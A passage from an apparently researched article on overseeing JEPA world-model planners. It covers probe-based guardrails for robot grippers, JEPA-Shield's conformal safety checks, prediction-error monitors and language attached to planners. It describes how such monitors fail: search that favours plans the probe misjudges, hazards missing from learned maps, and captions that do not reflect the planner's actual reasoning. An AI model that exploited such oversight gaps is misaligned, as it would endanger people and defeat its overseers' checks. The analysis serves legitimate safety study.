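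Vendrov also questioned how separate the world model, actor, cost and configurator would stay. If engineers trained them together, some parts might learn policies of their own. The two LeWAM planners already weaken one of these separations by design, because they use a learned policy to propose actions.

Byrnes objects to the intrinsic cost itself. He argues that the design could lead to controllable agents only if somebody solves the hard technical problem of what to put in that module. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, proposes changes to the architecture that might address this. The disagreement would remain even if people could read every embedding, because they could still write the wrong rule.

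### Keep the gripper away from the hand

Suppose engineers have chosen a good rule: the gripper must stay at least 10 cm from any human hand. They could write it as

guardrail cost = w · max(0, 10 − d(ẑ))

where d(ẑ) is the distance in centimetres between gripper and hand in the predicted embedding ẑ, and w is a weight. At 12 cm the cost is zero, and at 4 cm it is 6w. Anyone can read this rule and agree with it. But an embedding has no entry for the distance to a hand, so d has to be a probe, and several things must go right before the cost rises when it should.

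| What has to work | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| People label the distance to a hand in training frames | The labelled frames contain no gloves, or no children |
| The encoder keeps the hand | A hand resting at the edge of the frame barely affects prediction, so training drops it |
| The predictor puts the hand and gripper in the right places | The person moves, and the model predicts only one future |
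| The probe works on predicted embeddings | Engineers trained it only on embeddings of real frames |
| The weight is large enough | Getting closer to the goal outweighs the penalty |

The fourth failure is that a network trained on embeddings of real images can be less accurate on predicted ones. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, trained such a network to estimate how many frames apart two embeddings were. On the original LeWorldModel weights, its average error was 10.37 frames when both embeddings came from real images and 18.04 when one was a prediction. On a more accurate copy of the model, using a prediction raised the error by only 3%. Training the network on predictions too largely fixed the problem, but Singh hadn't noticed it until testing a second model.

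The search makes small probe errors more dangerous because it favors candidates with a low total cost. If 2,000 of V-JEPA 2-AC's 8,000 candidates would bring the gripper too close to a hand and the probe misses 1% of those, 20 dangerous movements get no penalty. If the goal is just behind the hand, those 20 may well have the lowest total cost. So even if the probe misses only 1% of dangerous candidates, the planner can choose a dangerous movement much more than 1% of the time.

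Rules about the robot's own body are much easier to enforce. A speed limit or a boundary around a fixed area can use measurements from the robot's joints instead of the embedding. V-JEPA 2-AC's cap on the size of each movement works this way. These guardrails are useful, but they can't protect a person's hand that enters the permitted area.

### When distance to the goal misleads

The task cost has the same weakness. The planner minimises a distance between embeddings, which can be small when the task isn't done, even if the goal sounds as clear as "get close to this photograph". If the photograph shows a tidy kitchen with a knife back in its block, a plan that leaves the knife on the floor might score nearly as well as one that puts it away.

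Singh measured how well embedding distance tracks real distance in TwoRooms, using a reproduction of LeWorldModel.

| True distance between two positions | Average distance between their embeddings |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.92 |
| 40–60 | 19.68 |
| 80–100 | 20.61 |
| 100–120 | 20.68 |
| 120–150 | 20.60 |
| 150–300 | 19.93 |

The distance stops rising beyond about 80 units and falls slightly beyond about 120. A dot that is far from its goal can therefore lower its cost by moving further away. This fits the planning results. The model reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away, and in 26 of the 37 failures at 100 steps, the dot ended up further from the goal than it started.

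The embedding did contain the dot's position, which a linear probe recovered with an R² of 0.99. Singh changed the cost without retraining the world model. Success on the far goals rose from 26% to 88% when the cost was the distance between decoded positions, and to 98% when it was the small network's estimate of the number of steps between two states.

The second cost tracked straight-line distance less closely, but it accounted for the wall between the two rooms. For pairs of positions equally far apart, it was 24% higher when the wall lay between them, while the original cost was 4% lower. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) similarly learns a cost from the timing of events in recordings. These costs are also easier for people to interpret, because they come in units such as steps or positions.

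The learned cost did much worse on the original LeWorldModel weights, where it reached 34% of far goals, compared with 70% for decoded positions and 14% for the usual distance. That model's predictions drifted further from embeddings of real images. The evidence comes from one toy environment, with one training run per model.

In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) found the same problem more widely. For pairs of frames, they correlated the distance between embeddings with the difference in task-relevant quantities, such as an object's position and angle. For LeWorldModel, the rank correlation was 0.13 on Push-T and 0.00 on a cube task, although probes could recover most of these quantities accurately. For DINO-WM, it was 0.70 and 0.46. They also proved that a linear probe can recover a state perfectly even when the correlation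 between the two sets of distances is arbitrarily close to zero. This is possible because the probe can magnify a faint signal that barely affects the planner's distance, as in the cracked cup example.

### Small objects in a still scene

In those cases the information was present but carried too little weight. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, from October 2026, describes a worse case in which the encoder lost the information. The researchers built a simulated pushing task with several small objects. A kind of LeWorldModel that solved 98% of Push-T trials solved 3 of 1,200 trials on this task.

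The planner's cost varied by only about 0.1% of its average across 1,000 random action sequences, which left the planner almost no basis for choosing between plans. Probes for the pusher's position were off by 163 pixels in a 512-pixel frame, hardly better than always guessing its average position.

Under random actions, the small objects moved 24 to 50 times less than Push-T's large block, so the encoder could ignore them with little penalty. SIGReg didn't prevent this, because it makes the embeddings vary without determining what they vary with. Doubling the objects' size made no difference, since they still rarely moved. Making the objects lighter and the pusher larger and faster raised the success rate to as much as 53%.

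The inverse-dynamics loss described in the earlier section on probes raised average success on the original task to 34.8%. Most of the successes came from trials where the pusher only had to reach a zone, which it did 99% of the time. It succeeded in 16% of the hard pushing trials and none of the very hard ones.

This is worrying for the rule about hands, because a person's hand resting on a table while a robot works takes up little of the picture, hardly moves, and doesn't respond to the robot's actions. The inverse-dynamics loss trains the encoder to keep whatever reveals the robot's action, which might not include the hand.

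A more direct remedy is to train with measurements of the physical state. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, call this state alignment. Alongside the inverse-dynamics loss, they add

‖G(zₜ₋₁, zₜ) − sₜ‖²

where sₜ is the measured state, such as positions and speeds, and G is a small network that estimates it from two successive embeddings. It needs two because a single frame may not reveal speed. Compared with inverse dynamics alone, state alignment raised success from 94% to 100% on TwoRooms, 63% to 85% on Reacher, 83% to 98% on Push-T and 85% to 87% on the cube task. After training, the planner needs only images.

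State alignment makes the state readable, but it doesn't directly make distances between embeddings track distances between states. Hu and colleagues compared two versions of LeWorldModel, one trained with an added network that had to recover the state and the other with a loss that rewarded a correlation between embedding distances and state distances. The distance loss improved average planning success on all five tasks they tried, by 2.5 to 10.2 percentage points with one search method. The added network gave less consistent gains.

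Both methods require someone to choose and measure the state. This usefully gives people some influence over what the planner's cost responds to, but neither method can account for an object missing from the measurements.

### JEPA-Shield checks plans in physical space

*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, November 2026) uses a frozen LeWorldModel to predict the results of a vehicle's movements, translates those predictions into positions and angles, and applies safety rules to these rather than to the embedding. The task is to park a simulated car, or a tractor with a trailer, using a camera that points straight down. The vehicle must not hit anything or leave the area, and the trailer must not jackknife.

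Two extra networks translate the model's embeddings into a path and a map, which people can inspect. The first uses the predicted embeddings and the planned actions to estimate how far the vehicle will move and turn. The second uses the encoder's features for the current image to mark each pixel as safe or unsafe, and its training penalises a missed obstacle more than a false one.

The path may be wrong, so the team adds a margin with a method called conformal prediction. They run the model on 1,000 recorded trips that it didn't train on and compare each predicted path with the real one. For each trip they keep only the largest error at any moment, after dividing every error by a typical scale for that moment and quantity:

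R = max over times h and quantities d of |true − predicted| / σ_{h,d}

They sort the 1,000 values and take the 951st smallest as q. The margin at time h is q · σ_{h,d} on either side of the prediction. If the next trip resembles the recorded ones, its largest error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so there is at least a 95% chance that the real path stays within the margin the whole way.

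Suppose q is 0.4 and the scale for position after four seconds is 50 cm, so the margin is 20 cm. A plan whose predicted path passes 15 cm from a parked car fails the check, because the real path might touch the car. For a trailer, a small uncertainty in angle can greatly widen the area it might cover.

The shield then checks whether the vehicle could always stop in time. It tests the first action followed by braking, then the first two actions followed by braking, and so on, and keeps the longest version that passes. If a later action fails, the vehicle still has a stopping plan that passed. The planner averages good candidates to make its final plan, and the average can be unsafe. For example, averaging a plan that steers left around a parked car with one that steers right gives a plan that drives into it. The shield therefore runs again on the final plan.

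Each vehicle faced 96 parking problems. A third set of 96 used a car in a photorealistic scene reconstructed from video of a real car park.

| Method | Car: parked | Trailer: parked | Photorealistic car: parked | Unsafe episodes, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel with a safety probe | 29.2% | 35.4% | 57.3% | 36.5%, 41.7%, 12.5% |
| JEPA-Shield without the shield | 75.0% | 60.4% | 84.4% | 34.4% for the trailer |
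| JEPA-Shield without the margin | 78.1% | 72.9% | 97.9% | Some for the car and trailer |
| Full JEPA-Shield | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% | None |

The safety probe in the first row is close to the guardrail cost described above. It estimates clearance from obstacles along each predicted path and adds a large penalty if the estimate is negative. With the trailer, more than four in ten episodes were still unsafe. A readable penalty on a learned estimate wasn't enough here. The full method did much better by checking physical paths, allowing for error and refusing plans that failed the check.

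Zero violations in 288 trials is strong evidence that violations are rare in these parking problems, though the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. The mathematical guarantee covers much less than the results do.

The shield's guarantee covers errors in predicted motion but not errors in the map of unsafe areas. If the map leaves out a parked car, the shield can approve a path straight through it. The method also assumes that obstacles stay still during the plan, but a person's hand would move. The guarantee applies at the end of each 0.2-second block of actions, and it assumes that the vehicle carries out the plan without replanning. In the tests, the vehicle replanned after every block. One trailer took 25.4 seconds to park, or about 127 plans, and a 5% chance of error in each plan gives no useful bound for the whole manoeuvre.

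The assumption that new trips resemble recorded ones may be the weakest. An expert or a controller chose the recorded actions, while the planner chooses its actions by searching through predictions, and that search can favour plans whose predictions are wrong. Kim and colleagues say that the guarantee doesn't cover every candidate at once, and that the selected plan must itself meet the assumption.

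### Driving scores with and without the safety terms

*AD-E2E-JEPA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, tests a planner that has an explicit goal but no guardrails. The planner is given the front-camera image recorded four seconds later as its goal. It picks the path, from a fixed set of driving paths, whose predicted embedding is closest to that image's embedding. The tests covered 12,146 real driving scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark.

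The paper reports one score with safety terms and one without them. For each scene, the full score is

collision × drivable area × direction × traffic lights × driving quality

The first four terms measure whether the car avoids collisions that are its fault, stays in the drivable area, goes the right way and obeys traffic lights. *WA-JEPA* (2026) explains that a single violation can reduce the whole score to zero because the terms are multiplied. Driving quality is a weighted average in which progress and time to collision each have a weight of 5, while lane keeping and two measures of comfort each have a weight of 2. The second score is driving quality alone.

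| Measure, out of 100 | 256 candidate paths | 8,192 candidate paths |
|---|---|---|
| Full score | 67.3 | 72.9 |
| Driving quality alone | 84.1 | 86.5 |
| No at-fault collision | 95.2 | 96.9 |
| Drivable area | 82.0 | 86.0 |
| Direction | 94.4 | 96.7 |
| Traffic lights | 99.6 | 99.7 |

A car that made excellent progress but drove onto the pavement could score 90 on driving quality and zero overall. Leaving the drivable area seems to explain most of the gap between the two scores. The driving quality score also includes some safety measures, such as time to collision and lane keeping.

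Getting closer to the goal didn't always make the driving safer, since a car can get closer by cutting a corner. Training the smaller-data version of the model on longer rollouts reduced its average distance from the true final position from 6.3 to 4.5 metres, but its drivable-area score fell from 82.4 to 80.9.

The goal images also inflate these scores, because a real car wouldn't have a photograph of where a human driver was about to end up. Zhu and colleagues separately used part of the same model in a network that imitates human driving and has no explicit cost. Without a goal image, this network scored 85.4 on the full measure, compared with the planner's best of 72.9. The imitator drove more safely by this measure, even though the planner's aim was easier to state. This is evidence against relying on a goal alone, but it doesn't show how well the planner would do with guardrails.

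### Checking predictions after each action

One kind of oversight doesn't require anyone to read an embedding. After each action, an engineer can compare the predicted embedding with the embedding of what the camera then recorded:

error = ‖P(z, a) − E(x′)‖

Here z is the embedding before the action a, and x′ is the frame after it. If the error is unusually large, the robot stops. LeCun proposes using the same kind of mismatch as a signal to retrain the world model or the critic.

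The error should rise if a cup slips out of the gripper, a person steps into the scene or somebody bumps the camera, provided the encoder represents the change. The monitor needs no labels or list of hazards, so it can react to problems nobody thought of. An engineer still has to choose the threshold. If false alarms were independent, a threshold that caused one on 5% of normal movements would interrupt about 60% of tasks with 18 movements. A threshold with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would interrupt about 2% of these tasks but miss more real faults.

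The alarm only means that the model's prediction was wrong. If the planner correctly predicts that the arm will knock over a glass, and the cost function doesn't penalize this, the error may be close to zero. The monitor also misses harm that comes later. An arm could put a cloth down beside a hot stove exactly as predicted, and the fire would start long after the last comparison. The monitor can detect an error only after the arm has moved, which is too late if the arm has hit someone's hand.

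A low error can also mean that the encoder has stopped representing the things that matter, as in the task with small objects. One check is to compare the error with how far the embedding moved. Over ten steps in that task, the prediction error was 12.4 times the true movement per step, about as bad as assuming that nothing would change. Another check is to feed the predictor many different actions from the same starting point and see whether its predictions differ. Of the 28 versions of the model in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, every one that scored below a certain threshold on this test failed at planning, and some above it also did badly.

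An accurate model does not necessarily plan well. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) measured this mismatch between prediction accuracy and planning performance in LeWorldModel. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) points out that even with accurate predictions, a planner can rank candidate actions in the wrong order if embedding distance is a poor measure of progress.

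Singh goes further and says that, across four models, those with less accurate predictions reached distant goals more often. The figures don't quite support that. The least accurate model, with an error of 0.829, had the highest success rate, at 80%, but the most accurate, with an error of 0.116, succeeded 26% of the time, more often than a model with an error of 0.410, which succeeded 14% of the time. The fourth model's error was not reported.

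RoboJEPA's larger predictors had lower errors and planned better, but they all shared one frozen encoder. Distances in embedding space depend on the encoder, and one encoder's error may be lower only because it leaves out whatever was hard to predict.

A more targeted monitor would compare predicted and actual values of the quantities in the rules. After each movement, an engineer could measure the distance between gripper and hand and compare it with the guardrail's prediction. With JEPA-Shield, the engineer could count how often the vehicle leaves its predicted margin. If that happened in much more than 5% of plans, the recorded trips would no longer be a good guide to the vehicle's behaviour. This would detect a failing guardrail sooner than an average over the whole embedding, but someone would again have to name the hazard and measure it.

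## Does attaching language to a JEPA planner make its plans readable?

One reason to expect a JEPA planner to be easier to oversee with language attached is that a written description can include hazards nobody named in advance, which probes and guardrails don't cover.

Researchers have combined JEPAs with language models in four ways: turning instructions into goal embeddings, turning embeddings into text, using a vision-language model to guide a JEPA's predictor, and training language models to predict embeddings. Most of this work aims at better performance, so any gain in readability is incidental and depends on where words enter or leave the system.

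### Turning an instruction into goal embeddings

V-JEPA 2-AC needs a photograph of the finished task, which is hard to supply before anyone has done the task. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) replaces the photograph with a sentence such as "reach the left of the dragon".

Their system, LAGO, has one predictor with two jobs. Given the current embedding and an action, it predicts the next embedding. Given the current embedding, an instruction and a number ρ between 0 and 1, it predicts the embedding at the point where that fraction of the remaining task is complete. It learns the second job from 10,000 demonstrations with written instructions. Suppose a demonstration runs from frame 0 to frame 20, and the software picks frames 4 and 12. Then

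ρ = (12 − 4) / (20 − 4) = 0.5

and the predictor learns to output the embedding of frame 12 from frame 4, the instruction and the number 0.5.

To plan, the software asks the predictor for five sub-goals, at ρ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. It then uses the cross-entropy method to find a series of 10 actions that minimises

Σₖ λᵏ · softminₕ MSE(ẑₕ, gₖ)

where ẑₕ is the predicted embedding after h actions, gₖ is the k-th sub-goal, MSE is the mean squared difference between them, and λ is a weight of at most 1 that favours earlier sub-goals. The soft minimum is close to the smallest value in the rollout. If three predicted states differ from a sub-goal by 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, the cost counts about 0.2, so a plan can pass near each sub-goal at any time. The software predicts new sub-goals whenever it replans.

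In Kingdom, a simulated grid world with deadly water, LAGO reached 84% of goals 10 steps away, while a network that imitated the demonstrations without planning reached 30%. With a simulated arm moving a cube, the imitation network did better than LAGO at the two longest distances, by 45% to 29% and 40% to 11%.

The planner minimises the distance to five vectors produced from the sentence. If "put the cup beside the sink" produced the embedding of a cup in the sink, the planner would search for actions that put it there, and the instruction in the log would still look right. Converting sentences to vectors does go wrong in practice. At long distances in Kingdom, LAGO did clearly worse with its own sub-goals than with correct ones. People can't check these sub-goals by eye, whereas they could check V-JEPA 2-AC's three photographs.

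### Keeping the instruction out of the prediction

A world model should predict the same result for the same action whatever the instruction. For example, if opening the gripper would drop a cup, the instruction doesn't change that. *JEPA Dots* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) enforces this by blocking every path from the instruction to the predictor, so the instruction affects only a policy that outputs movements. When the researchers swapped instructions but kept the images and actions the same, the policy's movements changed but the predictions stayed exactly the same. In 50 of 60 test scenes, the simulated robot could carry out either of two goals on request.

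JEPA Dots succeeded in 84.9% of trials on 40 simulated tasks in its main run, and in 81.9% on average over three runs. However, it doesn't plan with its world model. The predictor helps train the image encoder, but the software doesn't use it when the robot acts, so there is no predicted future behind a movement to read.

*V-JEPA Policy* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives its predictor the instruction but no candidate action, so the forecast is closer to what a demonstrator would do next than to what a particular movement would cause. The policy takes as input the predictor's intermediate vectors at the positions of the current frames, not the final forecast, so even a perfect caption of the forecast could miss what the policy used. Pretraining the predictor on Droid's videos and instructions raised average success on two tasks with a real two-armed robot from 45% to 80%.

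A readable step can also be part of the control loop. In Lee's *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026), a small network picks one skill from a fixed list, and the choice affects both the prediction and the movement. An overseer could block a skill before the robot uses it, which is impossible with a caption written afterwards. But an overseer can learn very little from a skill label about where the gripper will go, and Lee derived the training labels from the gripper's commands. The system succeeded in 40% of 200 episodes on long simulated tasks, a result from a single training run.

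### Turning embeddings into text

Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model so that the language model could answer questions about videos. A small network converts the encoder's vectors into the kind of vector the language model normally receives for a word. The team first trained this network alone on image captions, then trained the rest of the system on questions and longer captions.

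With 88.5 million training examples, the system scored 84.0% on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about videos, compared with 82.7% for the previous best model of its size. In a separate comparison of frozen encoders attached to the same language model, V-JEPA 2 averaged 52.3% over seven tests, and the best image encoder, which had learned from captions, averaged 49.1%. Vectors learned without any text evidently contain a lot of information that a language model can put into words.

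Those words describe real footage after it was recorded, though, not a plan. The system that produces them doesn't include the predictor that forecasts the results of the arm's movements, and the arm ran without the language model.

*VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2025) makes text part of what the JEPA predicts. Each training example has a video or image, a question and an answer. V-JEPA 2 embeds the video or image, a text encoder embeds the answer, and a predictor estimates the answer's embedding from the visual embedding and the question. Training moves the prediction towards the right answer's embedding and away from those of other answers. A separate decoder turns the predicted embedding into words when needed.

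Chen and colleagues give the example of asking what will happen if someone flips a light switch down. "The lamp is turned off" and "room will go dark" are both good answers with almost no words in common. Their embeddings can be close together, so the predictor doesn't have to predict a specific wording. In a matched comparison after 15 million training examples, VL-JEPA scored 41.0% on video classification, while an ordinary vision-language model with about twice as many trainable parameters scored 27.2%.

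An embedding that ignores wording can also lose distinctions that matter. The team tested whether the text encoder placed two correct descriptions of an image closer to each other than to a wrong one, which would happen a third of the time by chance. The encoder passed 42.0% of the time when the wrong description had two objects swapped, and 35.9% of the time on a test of spatial wording. Both scores were the best of any model compared. "The cup is left of the knife" and "the knife is left of the cup" may therefore have almost the same embedding, and a small prediction error could turn one into the other.

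VL-JEPA's answers can also be wrong about what is in plain view. On POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a given object is in a photograph, it was right 85.7% of the time with the real image available.

To save computation, VL-JEPA can wait to decode text until its embeddings change noticeably. On videos of people doing practical tasks, writing a description roughly every 2.9 seconds worked as well as writing one every second. The method often averages the embeddings between descriptions, so the text might not mention a hand that appeared for half a second.

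### A vision-language model that guides the predictor

In *ThinkJEPA* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues use two models to forecast what a video will show next. A V-JEPA encoder processes every frame of a short window. Meanwhile, Qwen3-VL Thinking, a vision-language model that writes out its reasoning, receives a few frames spread across the whole observation and a general request to summarise them. The software collects the second model's internal vectors from several layers. It converts them into two vectors, γ and β, for each layer of the JEPA's predictor, and uses these to rescale and shift the predictor's own vectors:

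z → γ ⊙ z + β

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. If z is (2, 3), γ is (1, 0.5) and β is (0, 1), then γ ⊙ z + β is (2, 2.5).

The predictor never receives the written reasoning, which might read "the person is about to lift the kettle" while γ and β carried something else. Zhang, Li and colleagues have a good engineering reason for not passing text to the predictor, which is that text loses information about contact, precise paths and fast motion. That loss also means the text would be an incomplete account of what the predictor received.

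On EgoDex, a set of videos of people using their hands, the guidance reduced the average error in predicted hand positions from 0.071 to 0.061. The vision-language model alone had an error of 0.142. The benefit was larger over 32-step rollouts, where the error fell from 0.142 to 0.111. It was much smaller, about 2%, on recordings of a robot pushing objects.

It is hard to tell which part of the reasoning helps. Five versions with less guidance, such as one given vectors from only one layer, all had errors of about 0.128, far worse than with no guidance. Scores this similar look more like a shared training problem than five separate effects. A more direct test would give the predictor guidance from a different video, like the swaps of continuous thoughts described earlier. If the forecast hardly changed, the content of the reasoning wouldn't matter much. ThinkJEPA makes forecasts but doesn't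 choose actions, and leaves planning to future work.

### Language models with a JEPA loss

*LLM-JEPA* (Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, 2025) applies the JEPA idea to training language models. The model trains on pairs of texts with the same content, such as a description of a program and its code. In addition to its usual training on words, it learns to predict one version's embedding from the other's. According to the survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), this improved on ordinary fine-tuning in several tests, including school maths and database queries, but it requires paired data.

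Later methods change where the training signal comes from. *DLLM-JEPA* (2026) makes two copies of a text, hides 20% of the words in one and 70% in the other, and trains the model to predict the second copy's embedding from the first. *ER-JEPA* (Pu, Fan and Lian, 2026) adds a memory of earlier pairs because closely aligned embeddings don't guarantee accurate predictions. *Semantic Tube Prediction* (Huang, LeCun and Balestriero) adds a penalty based on the hypothesis that a text's hidden states follow a locally straight path.

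None of this turns a language model into a planner or makes it reason in vectors. A model trained with LLM-JEPA still writes its answer one token at a time, so readers can see as much of its chain of thought as before. *Semantic Step Prediction* (2026), which builds on the straight-path idea, says its method is not a JEPA because it has no target encoder, no learned predictor and no loop that feeds embeddings back.

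### Reasoning in embeddings and writing afterwards

Liu, Chen and Woodruff (2025), in *JEPA-Reasoner*, do have such a loop. Their system consists of a Reasoner, which produces a chain of vectors, and a Talker, which turns the finished chain into text. The Reasoner starts as an ordinary language model. The team then removes its word output layer and trains each output vector to point in the same direction as a target embedding:

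loss = 4 · (1 − cos(h_pred, h_target))

The targets come from a slowly updated copy of the model's own token embeddings, much like V-JEPA 2's targets. When answering a question, the Reasoner feeds each predicted vector back into itself, as Coconut does.

Unlike Coconut's thoughts, each vector has a direct target that belongs to a token, and this seems to make the vectors easier to read. In one test, a small version of the model had to find a route through a branching tree of letters. Its predicted vectors were usually close to a mixture of two sibling branches, and the correct branch had the larger weight 99.89% of the time. For example, a vector of roughly 0.8 N + 0.3 O would mean that the model favoured branch N but retained some information about O.

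On GSM8K, JEPA-Reasoner scored 51.9% with eight worked examples in the prompt, compared with 20.8% for an ordinary model trained on the same data. With five examples it scored 39.4%. The paper reports the rise from 39.4% to 51.9% as a 131.7% improvement, but it is 31.7%. The paper doesn't compare JEPA-Reasoner with Coconut on GSM8K, but on an artificial grammar task JEPA-Reasoner scored 45.9% and Coconut scored 37.4%.

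Because the Talker writes only after the reasoning is complete, a wrong word can't affect later steps. Liu, Chen and Woodruff present this as a strength, but it is a drawback for an overseer. The model doesn't need the text to reason, so correcting a sentence wouldn't change the reasoning.

The team tested whether the text follows the vectors. They gave the Talker the opening of a sentence about Francis Bacon, along with the Reasoner's vectors for a sentence about Jean-Paul Sartre. The text soon switched to Sartre. When they replaced the vectors with random noise, the text became incoherent. With the correct vectors but a random opening, the Talker wrote mostly sensible text but inserted the name "Richardson", which was not in the original sentence. These tests are weak evidence because they used only two sentences, both from the training data. But changing the vectors and checking the text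 is the right kind of test, and few systems that attach language to a JEPA have been tested this way.

### Would a caption explain the movement?

No published study appears to have turned a JEPA planner's predictions for its candidate actions into text and checked the result. In the closest experiments, models predict what people in a kitchen will do next. Assran and colleagues used V-JEPA 2's original predictor, which does not take actions as input, to predict an embedding one second ahead. They trained a probe to name the coming action from fixed lists of verbs and nouns. Averaged over action types, the right action was among the probe's top five guesses 39.7% of the time.

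In one failure, the suggestions included the plausible label "put down spices package", but the object was a package of tea. The probe also received the embeddings of the current frames, so it isn't clear how much the probe relied on the prediction.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned VL-JEPA for the same task, and it scored 34.2% one second ahead and 11.7% ten seconds ahead. Some errors are unavoidable, since a person at a sink might do several things next. VL-JEPA also differs from a planner in that it predicts the embedding of a text about the future rather than the embedding of a scene.

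Existing parts might be enough to caption V-JEPA 2-AC's predictions. The predictor's outputs are meant to match the encoder's, so a language model trained to describe the frozen encoder's embeddings might describe the predictions too. Like an image decoder, though, it would fill in whatever is typical. An engineer could check for this by feeding it embeddings from an unrelated clip. If it still wrote "the robot puts the cup on the table", the sentence would have come from the language model rather than the embeddings.

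Even an accurate caption would usually leave out why the planner selected a movement. V-JEPA 2-AC compares thousands of short movements, and "the gripper moves towards the cup" might be true of many of them. One could score best because it put the gripper 2 mm closer to its position in the goal photograph, or because it made a shadow match better. A language model asked for the reason could write that the cup was easier to reach from the left, which sounds sensible but doesn't correspond to anything in the calculation.

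Captions are probably better for noticing hazards than for explaining choices. "A hand is under the gripper" would be worth reading even if it had no effect on the plan. Engineers could make words affect the plan by including language in the planner's objective, but Barbeau and colleagues' comparisons suggest that this is difficult. They tested PE-Core, which scores how well an image matches a sentence, with a perfect simulator in place of a world model. PE-Core succeeded in 6% of trials in Kingdom and none in a task with a drawer, a window and a cube. A larger model that judges progress from images and instructions took 0.45 seconds per image. At that speed, scoring the 8,000 predictions behind one of V-JEPA 2-AC's movements would take an hour.

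### Are the two designs merging?

None of the systems above feeds its own vector predictions back to itself both to reason and to plan physical actions. A system that did both would merge the designs.

| System | Chains vectors to reason | Chains vectors to predict physical events | Chooses actions by comparing predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAGO | No | Yes | Yes |
| JEPA Dots | No | No | No |
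| V-JEPA Policy | No | No, one forecast per decision | No |
| V-JEPA 2 with a language model | No | No | No |
| VL-JEPA | No | No, one prediction per question | No |
| ThinkJEPA | No, it reasons in words | Yes | No |
| LLM-JEPA | No | No | No |
| JEPA-Reasoner | Yes | No | No |

Neither LAGO nor JEPA-Reasoner combines reasoning with physical prediction. LAGO's predictor accepts instructions and actions, but it uses an instruction only to set sub-goals and does no further reasoning about it. JEPA-Reasoner reasons, but it has no physical world to predict and no cost function to minimise. ThinkJEPA contains both a reasoning model and a physical predictor, but they are separate networks, and the reasoning model still generates text.

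So far, then, JEPA models and continuous-thought language models are known to share components and training losses, and in one clear case a JEPA objective has produced continuous reasoning. Chen and colleagues, who cite Coconut as related work, hope that VL-JEPA will become a foundation for reasoning in vectors across vision and text. A robot built that way might use no words between receiving an instruction and moving, unless its designers kept a step like Lee's skill label.
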